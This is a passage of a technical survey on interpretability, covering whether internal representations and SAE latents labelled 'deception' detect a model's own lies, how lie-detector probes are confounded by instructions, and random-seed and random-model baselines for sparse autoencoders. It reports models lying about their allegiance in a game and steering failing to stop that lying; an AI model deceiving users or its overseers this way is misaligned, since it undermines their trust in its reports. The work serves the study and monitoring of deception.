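On the usual definition, a liar states something that she doesn't believe. A claim about a model's own lies therefore needs an account of what it would be for a model to believe something. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for an internal representation of truth, which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

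- Accuracy: the representation should be mostly correct on questions whose answers the model ought to know.
- Coherence: it should respect logic and survive rewording, so that "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" receive opposite values.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model should use it, in the way that beliefs guide action, to determine its output.

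Accuracy is not enough to show that a probe detects truth, because researchers can measure it only on questions with settled answers. On those questions, the true answers are also the ones that are easy to verify online and that most Westerners believe. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that seemed to detect truth but whose developers had used no sentences with "not". When the two researchers added such sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences.

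Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent representation shouldn't mark both "even" and "odd" as true. However, many properties other than truth are also coherent, such as being believed by most Westerners. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction of truth seemed to differ between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

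Accuracy corresponds to Harding's condition on information, and both accounts require that the model use the representation. Misrepresentation needs no separate standard here, since anything that marks statements as true or false can mark one wrongly. Use is harder to establish for belief than for grammar because an honest speaker and a liar both benefit from true beliefs but say opposite things.

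### Three readings of one label

A latent labelled "deception" may track only the vocabulary of deceit, as in the earlier example of the word "lie". It may instead track fiction about liars, or the model's own lies. Each reading predicts a different pattern:

| Input | Vocabulary of deceit | Fiction about liars | The model's own lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dictionary entry for "deceit" | active | silent | silent |
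| A scene in which a swindler sells a fake painting, with no word for lying | silent | active | silent |
| The model denies knowing a password that is in its instructions | silent | silent | active |
| The model gives a wrong answer by mistake | silent | silent | silent |

The latent could meet all of Harding's conditions on the second reading and still be useless as a lie detector. It might carry information about which characters are lying, help the model continue a detective story, and sometimes lead the model to treat an honest witness as a liar. It would then represent deception in fiction. To defend the third reading, a researcher also needs to find something in the model that a lie would contradict, such as a representation of truth that meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. She could then check whether the latent is active when the model's statements conflict with that representation.

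Some evidence suggests that labels of this kind mislead. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had models play a game in which a secret leader could win by lying about its allegiance. Gemma Scope latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" mostly did not activate when the models lied. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, steering more than 100 deception-related latents did not stop the model from lying, although similar steering did stop it from mentioning bananas. These results are preliminary, with only 2 to 30 games per model. They fit the view that the latents track deceit as a topic, but the automatic labels may also be poor.

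An experiment in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found an effect in the same Llama model on a different task, a truthfulness benchmark. The model scored 0.44 with deception-related latents suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. Both experiments included a latent labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". Such latents may influence factual answers without controlling lies in a game, so a claim that a model uses them should name the task.

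### Near-miss concepts

A near-miss concept is one that usually accompanies the concept in the claim but can occur without it. For deception, an obvious candidate is an instruction to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes probes trained on identical statements that follow a request to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The paper interprets these probes as detectors of intent, but a probe could also separate the examples by detecting which request came before the statement.

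*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how well a probe would appear to detect lies if it detected only the instruction. Let $d_h$ be the rate at which the model lies when told to be honest, and $d_d$ the rate when told to deceive. With equally many of both instructions, the probe's verdict is right about whether the model lied at the rate

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_h) + d_d\right]$$

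If the model always obeys, the rate is 100% and the probe looks like a perfect lie detector. If the model lies 10% of the time when told to be honest and 60% of the time when told to deceive, the rate falls to 75%. The paper also found that its probes could still distinguish the two instructions when the response made no claim that could be a lie.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built test sets in which truth and a near-miss point in opposite directions. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", obeys it. A probe that tracks obedience will therefore prefer the wrong answer. Another set makes false answers more probable than true ones, and a third gives the model a persona who privately believes something false. Each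 of the eight existing probes that they tested failed on at least one set. A new probe, trained partly on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three, so the difficulty lies at least partly in the training examples.

### Representing a state and being in it

Even a latent that reliably tracks a model's own lies would not show that the model intends to deceive. A novelist writing about a fraud uses a detailed representation of fraudulent intent to decide what her character will say. Disturbing that representation would make the dialogue less convincing, so it would pass a test of whether she uses it, but she isn't trying to defraud anyone. A language model may likewise use information about intentions to continue a text without having those intentions.

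Williams and colleagues draw a related distinction between a proposition and the attitude a system takes towards it. One person may believe that the house is on fire, and another may intend to set it on fire. We can't tell from an item's content, "the house is on fire", which attitude is present, if any. On the standard view in philosophy, to deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally. Whether language models have intentions or beliefs is highly controversial, and Harding's conditions leave the question open because they concern only what a component represents.

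The experiment on reports of subjective experience raises the same problem. When researchers suppressed latents related to deception and role play, the Llama model nearly always claimed to have experiences, and when they amplified the latents, it mostly stopped. This is evidence that the latents influence the reports. Suppression might reveal true reports that the model otherwise conceals, or it might only make the model more likely to produce such text.

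Each test covers only part of the role an intention plays, so several tests together could support a stronger conclusion. Researchers might find a state that persists through a conversation, selects means to an end and changes the plan when those means fail. Functionalists, who identify a mental state by the role it plays, would count a state as an intention if it played the whole role of one. Others think something more is necessary, such as consciousness. The conclusion would therefore depend on a theory of the mental state as well as on the tests.

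### Writing the claim down

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make falsifiability part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability. A researcher can make a claim about a latent falsifiable by writing it down before looking at the test results. With invented numbers, such a record might read:

- Model: the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B.
- Layer and item: one numbered latent from a named dictionary at layer 20, averaged over the tokens of the model's answer.
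- Strength of the claim: the latent tracks the concept, with no claim about use.
- Input range: one-sentence answers in English to factual questions.
- Concept: an answer that contradicts the one the model gave in all of ten neutral runs.
- Near-misses: honest answers after an instruction to deceive, mistakes that the model also makes in neutral runs, stories about liars, and questions about the word "lie".
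- Pass marks: active on at least 80% of the lies and on at most 5% of each near-miss set, with 200 examples in every set.

How a concept is defined can decide the result. When a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat, the usual philosophical definition of lying excludes the statement because it is role play. von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie because it contradicts the answer the model consistently gives as an ordinary assistant. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since the user reads the same falsehood either way. The ten neutral runs in the example follow *Telling FIBS* (2026), which is more favourable to probes. Its procedure keeps a multiple-choice question only if the model chooses the same letter all ten times, then uses a hint to press the model into changing its answer.

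The pass marks apply to each near-miss set separately because an average can hide a failure. Suppose a researcher pools 900 easy examples with 100 honest answers that follow an instruction to deceive, and a latent is active on none of the easy examples but on 40 of the honest answers. Its overall false-alarm rate is 4%, which is within the limit, but its rate on the honest answers is 40%. The researcher may respond by narrowing the claim to exclude instructions to deceive, but she then needs new examples to test the narrower claim. Meeting the pass marks is also weak evidence for the claim unless random directions fail to meet them.

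## Baselines: how well random components score

When a latent passes a test, a researcher still needs to know how often it would have passed if the model or the dictionary had learned nothing. In the earlier example, where genuine latents passed 90% of the time and artefacts 20%, one pass raised the probability that a candidate was genuine from 50% to 82%. If artefacts pass 85% of the time, the probability rises only to $0.9/(0.9 + 0.85)$, or 51%. A baseline estimates how often artefacts pass. The researcher replaces something that should matter with random values, reruns the test and compares the results.

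A researcher can randomise either the language model or the dictionary. If a score stays about as high with a random model, it doesn't depend on anything the model learned. If it stays about as high with a random dictionary, it doesn't depend on the directions or activation patterns the dictionary learned.

### Dictionaries trained on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

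- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training began
- a model whose weights are all random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- a model with the same kind of random weights that keeps its trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the input
- a control, which is the trained model with a new random vector in place of the embedding each time a token occurs

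Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each of 100 latents sampled from each dictionary. It then received passages with some tokens marked and judged from the label whether those tokens activated the latent. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to 0.5. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. The trained and random scores differed more in the smallest model, and in 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had found that label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

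A random network can produce labelable latents because it preserves structure that is already in its input. Suppose that an input is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are directions, $z$ is a list of mostly zeros and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions have changed but the sparse list $z$ has not, so a dictionary can still find $z$. In text, $z$ may be little more than a record of which token is present. The word "small" enters a random model as the same vector every time, and a latent can learn to detect that vector. The control removes this regularity. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random networks make their inputs sparser, but they left open which effect matters more in transformers.

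The nine latents from random models shown as examples fit this explanation, since each is active on a single token, such as "small", "tasks" or "papers". Some of the labels describe more than a token. One latent is active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label describes people or bodies that have authority over something.

To measure how far a latent depends on particular tokens, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activity,

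$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token $t$. A latent that responds only to "small" has an entropy of zero. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models it stayed low. High entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction, because the control had high entropy throughout. But only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and also matched their labels well.

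Participants in a forum discussion of the result, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, mostly blamed the scoring method. One pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to label, so they raise the average for a random model. The same participant cited Anthropic's 2023 experiment, in which a random one-layer model also produced many single-token latents, but the researchers could make little sense of the others. This is compatible with the paper's claim that trained models do yield more complex latents and that average label scores don't measure the difference.

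A model with random weights could therefore easily contain a latent like the earlier "deception" example, which responds only to the word "lie". A high label score would then not be evidence that training had taught the model anything about deceit.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the dictionary. They compared ordinary dictionaries with three restricted kinds:

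- Frozen decoder: the directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns when to activate each latent.
- Frozen encoder: random weights determine which inputs a latent responds to, while the activation threshold and the decoder directions are learned.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction may move, but its cosine similarity to its random start must stay at 0.8 or above. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

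The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. The researchers ran three tests besides reconstruction. In the interpretability test, one language model labelled a latent and another used the label to predict which of 100 passages activated that latent. The sparse probing test selected the single latent that best separated examples of a concept from other examples, then measured how accurately a classifier could detect the concept from that latent alone.

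The third test, causal editing, replaces some of a token's latent values with those of another token. After a successful edit from Paris to Tokyo, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit changes the chosen fact and how well it leaves the others unchanged.

The best restricted dictionary for each test came close to the trained one. Interpretability was 0.87 against 0.90 for the trained dictionary, sparse probing 0.69 against 0.72, and causal editing 0.73 against 0.72. However, different restricted dictionaries produced these scores, as the results for the BatchTopK design show:

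| Dictionary | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Variance explained measures how well a dictionary reconstructs activations. It is 0 if the dictionary does no better than always returning the average activation, and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect.

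The sparse probing result is the easiest to explain, because the test picks the best of many candidates. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, but the best of 73,728 random directions has a similarity of about 0.09 to any given concept direction. Suppose that examples with and without the concept lie 10 standard deviations apart along the concept's own direction, with the same spread in every direction. Along the best random direction they are 0.9 standard deviations apart, which is enough to classify about 67% of them correctly. A dictionary this large can therefore score near 0.7 even though none of its latents was trained to find the concept.

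The causal editing result is less damaging than it looks. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely on the first part of the score and succeed completely on the second. Relative to that baseline, the trained dictionary gains 0.22 and the frozen decoder gains 0.05. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, even the trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a near-tie there is uninformative.

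Only the soft-frozen decoder equals the trained dictionary at editing, and its directions are far from random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its start $d_0$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $d_0$. Training can choose $u$, so a latent can reach a similarity of 0.6 to a real concept direction, about thirty times what is typical by chance. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept direction has almost no chance of lying within 0.8 of any random start. That rules out close matches but allows partial ones. When they raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which still permits a similarity of about 0.3 to a concept, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681.

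Interpretability scores need similar caution. Labels describe when a latent is active, which depends on the encoder, and the soft-frozen dictionary's encoder trains freely. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. Random activation patterns are therefore sometimes easy to label, but much less often than comparing 0.87 with 0.90 might suggest.

### Recovering known concepts

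Nobody knows the correct list of directions for a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data whose directions they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them in varying amounts. Some directions occurred far more often than others. To match the data, they trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at a time. They counted a direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it. The closest of 3,200 random latents would typically reach only about 0.34.

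Three of the four designs recovered between 7% and 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent, while explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth design, TopK, recovered more. When all directions were equally frequent, the BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries each recovered only 3 of 3,200 but still explained 67% of the variance. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct well even when almost all of its directions are wrong.

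It is harder to say how often this happens in language models. The artificial data has five dimensions for each active direction, while the dictionaries for Gemma used 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, or about fourteen dimensions each, which should make the directions easier to separate. But Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic data to be more difficult, because the directions in their artificial data occur independently, while real concepts are correlated. On a separate artificial benchmark with correlations, TopK again came closest to the true directions. But on Gemma, restricted versions of TopK remained competitive with the trained version, so success on artificial data may not carry over.

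### How much the results rule out

An early version of the paper by Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The later version calls the findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The narrower conclusion fits the evidence better. If a random component scores as well as a trained one, the score can't establish what the trained one learned, but the trained one may have learned something the test doesn't measure.

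In the paper's own statistical tests across models, layers and designs, trained dictionaries were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at sparse probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20.

The gaps may be narrow because the tests are poor. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the tests in SAEBench, a widely used collection that includes the sparse probing and causal editing tests above. The targeted probe perturbation test removes the latents most important for detecting one profession and checks whether detection of other professions suffers less. With 500 latents removed, scores fell as the dictionary trained, which would suggest that an untrained dictionary is better. Chanin advises against using this test or a related one, spurious correlation removal, to judge dictionaries.

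Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared several measures on image models and found that only two reliably separated trained dictionaries from untrained ones. The first scores how well latents match concepts that people had annotated. The second uses pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. The latents matched to "striped belly" should switch on for the second image. However, an untrained dictionary is easier to tell apart from a trained one than a partly frozen dictionary is, so it would be worth repeating both tests with frozen encoders and decoders.

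### Choosing a baseline and reporting the gap

The right baseline depends on the claim:

| Claim | Baseline |
|---|---|
| The model learned the concept in training | A new dictionary trained on a random copy of the model, with the same text and settings |
| The dictionary learned the model's directions | Dictionaries with a frozen encoder, a frozen decoder and a soft-frozen decoder |
| This latent tracks the concept | The best latent that the same search finds in a dictionary with a frozen encoder |
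| Changing this latent edits the output as claimed | The same edit in a dictionary with a frozen decoder, and an edit that changes nothing |
| The latent reappears with other seeds | The similarity between random dictionaries of the same size |

Agreement between sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds needs to be compared with a chance level. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that decoder directions can agree between seeds barely more than chance even when reconstruction appears to have converged. Probes and comparisons between models also need their own chance levels.

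The baseline should have the same dictionary size, data and training budget as the candidate, and the researcher should search it as thoroughly. If she chose a "deception" latent from 70,000 because it met her thresholds, she should check whether any of 70,000 latents with random activation patterns also meet them. Similarly, a larger dictionary contains more candidates and so gets better matches by chance, which is why Klotz and colleagues subtract the matching score of an untrained dictionary.

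Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the baselines with several seeds and reading the gap separately for each test. A report should give both scores, the gap and its uncertainty. For sparse probing with BatchTopK, the standard deviations over three seeds were 0.026 for the trained dictionary and 0.014 for the frozen decoder, so the gap and its standard error are

$$0.721 - 0.692 = 0.029 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.026^2 + 0.014^2}{3}} \approx 0.017$$

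With only three seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the trained dictionary's advantage runs from about −0.02 to 0.08. The experiment is consistent with both no advantage and a substantial one, so "indistinguishable with three seeds" would be a fairer description than "equal".

If each dictionary was trained only once, Chanin's estimates give a minimum standard for the gap between their scores. He repeated each evaluation five times on the same dictionary and calculated how far apart two single scores must be before chance in the evaluation is unlikely to explain the gap. The threshold was 0.035 for sparse probing with one latent and 0.016 for automatic labelling. Neither includes differences between training runs, so a gap just above the threshold still needs to be tested with more training seeds.

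## Retraining the dictionary with another random seed

Researchers can test whether a latent depends on the dictionary's random starting weights by retraining the dictionary with only the seed changed and checking whether the latent appears again. If it rarely does, there is little reason to describe it as a direction that the model itself uses.

### Matching latents between runs

Latents have no natural order, so latent 512 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 9,031 in the next. The researcher first has to pair them, usually by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in the first dictionary with the most similar one in the second, even if several latents share a partner. One-to-one matching gives each latent its own partner, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity.

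The two rules can disagree. Suppose that two latents in run A have these similarities to two latents in run B:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. One-to-one matching maximises total similarity, so it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 ($0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4$) rather than A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 ($0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2$). If a match requires a similarity of at least 0.7, both latents reappear under nearest-neighbour matching, but only A2 does under one-to-one matching. In practice, the choice seems to matter little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a 98% overlap between the latents matched by the two rules.

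With several retrained dictionaries, the researcher can estimate how often a particular latent reappears. Gerasimov and colleagues choose one dictionary as the anchor and compare it with $N$ others. For an anchor latent with direction $d_i$, the estimated reappearance probability is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\left(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right]$$

where $d_j^{(k)}$ is direction $j$ in dictionary $k$, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. They call a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

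A few seeds give only a rough estimate of how often a latent reappears. A latent that reappears in 75% of runs has a 56% chance of appearing in both of two retrained dictionaries, so "found with all three seeds" is a much weaker claim than "stable" in this sense. If a "deception" latent reappears in 18 of 20 runs, the estimated rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 97%.

Some researchers instead report one average for the whole dictionary. *Position* recommends the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, which is the average absolute cosine similarity between latents matched one-to-one. It reports 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on language-model activations and argues that high consistency is achievable. An average of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.80, or that 70% of the pairs are identical and the rest have a similarity of 0.33. To support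 a claim about one latent, researchers therefore need that latent's own similarity scores across seeds.

### How far 0.7 is from chance

Two random directions in a space with $d$ dimensions have a cosine similarity of about zero on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The best of $M$ random directions does better, but if the directions are spread evenly, its expected similarity to a given direction is at most about

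$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln M}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 16{,}384}{768}} \approx 0.16$$

These numbers are for the GPT-2 dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues studied. A similarity of 0.7 there is therefore far higher than chance would produce.

Real directions aren't spread evenly, and crowding them into fewer dimensions raises the chance level. If all 16,384 lay at random within a 20-dimensional part of the space, about three of them would typically have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any given direction. To account for this clustering, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, built a baseline by randomly rotating one of two dictionaries. This preserves the angles between its latents but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. No pair reached 0.7. The baseline is still somewhat lenient, because the rotation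 also moves the directions out of the region where the model's activations are concentrated.

Interpreting weak agreement between dictionaries requires knowing how much agreement to expect by chance. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, trained dictionaries of 512 latents on 128-dimensional activations from small networks that solve physics equations. The average similarity after matching was between 0.33 and 0.37. The nearest of 512 random directions would typically reach about 0.26, so these dictionaries agreed only slightly more than random ones. Yet some of their latents correlated strongly with physical quantities, at up to 0.95. A latent can therefore fit a concept well in one dictionary and have no close counterpart in a dictionary trained with another seed.

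Two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are also far from identical. The angle between them is about 46 degrees, and about half of each direction's squared length is perpendicular to the other. Two latents that each match a third at 0.7 may even be perpendicular, so it makes sense to check that matched latents also behave alike. Lim and colleagues compared their activity across tokens and found a median correlation of 0.90 for the best matches and at most 0.03 for the second-best, so latents did not pass the threshold merely by pointing in a nearby direction.

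### How many latents reappear

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched latents between dictionaries trained with different random seeds, once by encoder rows and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings chose the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. Dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

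They then trained seven more dictionaries for Pythia-160M. About 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each of the other dictionaries, only about 1% would have had no match in any of the eight. Some latents therefore depend much more on the seed than others, so a reappearance probability for each latent is more useful than one percentage for the whole dictionary.

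Gerasimov and colleagues estimated these probabilities with 96 TopK dictionaries trained on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each dictionary had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time, and was trained on a billion tokens. They classed 52.2% of the latents as stable, 9.8% as unstable, and the remaining 38% as in between. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75.

Such percentages describe a training recipe as much as a model. Lim and colleagues and Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, both trained TopK dictionaries on layer 3 of Pythia-70M with three seeds, and got very different results:

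| Work | Model and dictionary size | Condition for reappearing | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | encoder and decoder, one other seed | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | encoder and decoder, one other seed | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | decoder, at least 95% of 95 other seeds | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 | decoder, both other seeds | 64% |
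| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, 16,384 | encoder and decoder, three seeds compared | under 2% |

The stricter rule explains only part of the last difference. Lim and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.79 to the nearest decoder direction, while Jedryszek and Crook found at most 0.32, so the recipes must also have mattered. One recipe used twice as many latents as the other, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less.

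Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all trained their dictionaries on activations that stayed the same, and in the same order, across runs. Lim and colleagues warn that this probably makes the dictionaries easier to match. A latent that reappears with a new seed might not reappear if the researcher also shuffled the data or used a different sample of text.

### What stable and unstable latents do

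A latent's label alone is a poor guide to whether the latent will reappear. In the experiment by Paulo and Belrose, one latent's label described abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The label predicted the latent's activity with 87% accuracy, but the latent's similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. On average, though, latents that reappeared in more dictionaries had better labels.

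The labels for stable and unstable latents also differed in wording. Among well-labelled latents in the GPT-2 experiment, "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Typical unstable latents responded to words starting with "Tor" or "wr", while typical stable ones responded to the phrase "no longer" or to words about peace and calm. Given only the labels, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups in 88 of 100 cases.

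Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much each group matters by setting some of its latents to zero and measuring the damage. Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which should remove about 1.6 times as many activations from the unstable group. Removing stable latents still did far more damage, both to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activation.

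These are averages over ordinary text. A latent active on one token in 100,000 has almost no effect on average loss, but it could be the one a deception monitor needs. The experiment also removed latents at random within each group, so a few of the unstable latents could still be important.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 model with random weights. The stable share fell sharply over a wide range of similarity thresholds, leaving most latents unstable. Labels for the random model's latents could still score highly, as in the baseline experiments described earlier, so retraining revealed a difference that label scores can miss. The result is also evidence against the idea that SAE training alone makes latents stable, regardless of what the model has learned.

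### Training on more data

A latent may fail to reappear because the dictionary has seen too little data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They used the same strict rule as Paulo and Belrose:

| Activations used | BatchTopK, strict matches | ReLU, strict matches |
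|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction settled much earlier, and was only modestly worse than the reference at 5 million activations and very close to it at 25 million. Accuracy at detecting concepts from a single latent was broadly similar at every size, and several other benchmark scores rose and fell without a clear trend. A researcher who stopped training when reconstruction stopped improving could therefore have latents that more data would have changed.

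Partial correspondence also appeared early. With 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder matchings already agreed on a partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents, although the average decoder similarity was only 0.45. Agreement on a partner doesn't guarantee that the two latents share a meaning. In one pair with moderate similarity, the label for the smaller run's latent described medical topics, while its partner's label described mathematical expressions and code.

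Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data rather than the seed. In two of their three printed example pairs, the matched latents occupy the same position in both dictionaries, and one of these two pairs has a similarity below 0.2. This would be very unlikely with independent starting weights, so the runs probably started from the same weights. If so, dictionaries trained with different seeds might have matched even less closely.

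More data doesn't remove the dependence on the seed altogether. In the GPT-2 experiment, the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off. It was 9.8% after a billion tokens and still about 8% after ten billion.

### Different latents in the same plane

Two runs may keep disagreeing because they describe the same part of activation space with different directions. The earlier colour example had red, green and blue at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in a plane. Suppose a second run places its three latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, where a colour wheel has yellow, cyan and magenta. The nearest directions in the two runs are 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. No pair reaches the 0.7 threshold, so all three latents count as having disappeared.

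Yet both sets span the whole plane. The first run describes the point $(1, 0)$ with red alone, and the second describes it as yellow plus magenta:

$$(0.5,\ 0.87) + (0.5,\ {-0.87}) = (1, 0)$$

Suppose a model represents hue as a circle in a plane. One training run learns latents for red, green and blue, and another learns latents for the hues between them, such as yellow. The first dictionary needs one active latent for a red point and two for a yellow point, and the second needs the reverse. If activations are spread evenly around the circle, the two dictionaries are equally good on average, and the starting weights determine which one training produces. If activations cluster at red, green and blue, the first dictionary is sparser and training is more likely to produce it. Differences between seeds can therefore mean that the data determine a plane but no particular directions within it.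 The claim "the model represents hue in this plane" could then be robust even though "the model has a latent for red" is not.

The example also shows that ignoring the sign of the cosine, as the average in *Position* does, can be misleading. Red and cyan point in opposite directions, so their similarity is −1, which has an absolute value of 1. The two runs would therefore agree perfectly on an absolute measure, although a latent for red and a latent for cyan are active on opposite inputs.

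Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this pattern in GPT-2. The unstable latents effectively used about 60% of the space's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Part of this gap may arise because there were fewer unstable latents (about 1,600) than stable ones (about 8,600). Stronger evidence is that the main directions of one run's unstable latents accounted for the unstable latents of other runs nearly as well as for its own.

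Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data in which the mechanism was certain to operate. Of 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, 80 were unrestricted and 20 lay in a single plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, which is roughly the chance that a random direction in a plane lies within 0.7 of a given one. The experiment shows that crowding into a plane is enough to cause instability, but not that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way, and they don't claim that it does.

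### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run. They calculated six quantities for each latent: how often it is active, how strongly it activates, how much it contributes to reconstruction, the size of its encoder row, its encoder bias, and its average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, which they call neighbour crowding.

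A simple classifier that used all six quantities scored 0.869, where the score is the probability that it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one. Crowding alone scored 0.816, and frequency of activation alone scored 0.610. A classifier fitted to Pythia-70M worked nearly as well on Pythia-160M. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing, but 0.772 after the researchers rescaled the six quantities to fit the new model. They excluded latents that reappeared with one of the other two seeds but not both, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

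Latents with close neighbours were more likely to be stable, which surprised the researchers. They had expected every run to find the same isolated directions, and different runs to find different directions in crowded regions. The result may be compatible with the idea of shared planes, because latents can share a plane without being close neighbours. In the colour example, the latents in each run share a plane but lie 120 degrees apart.

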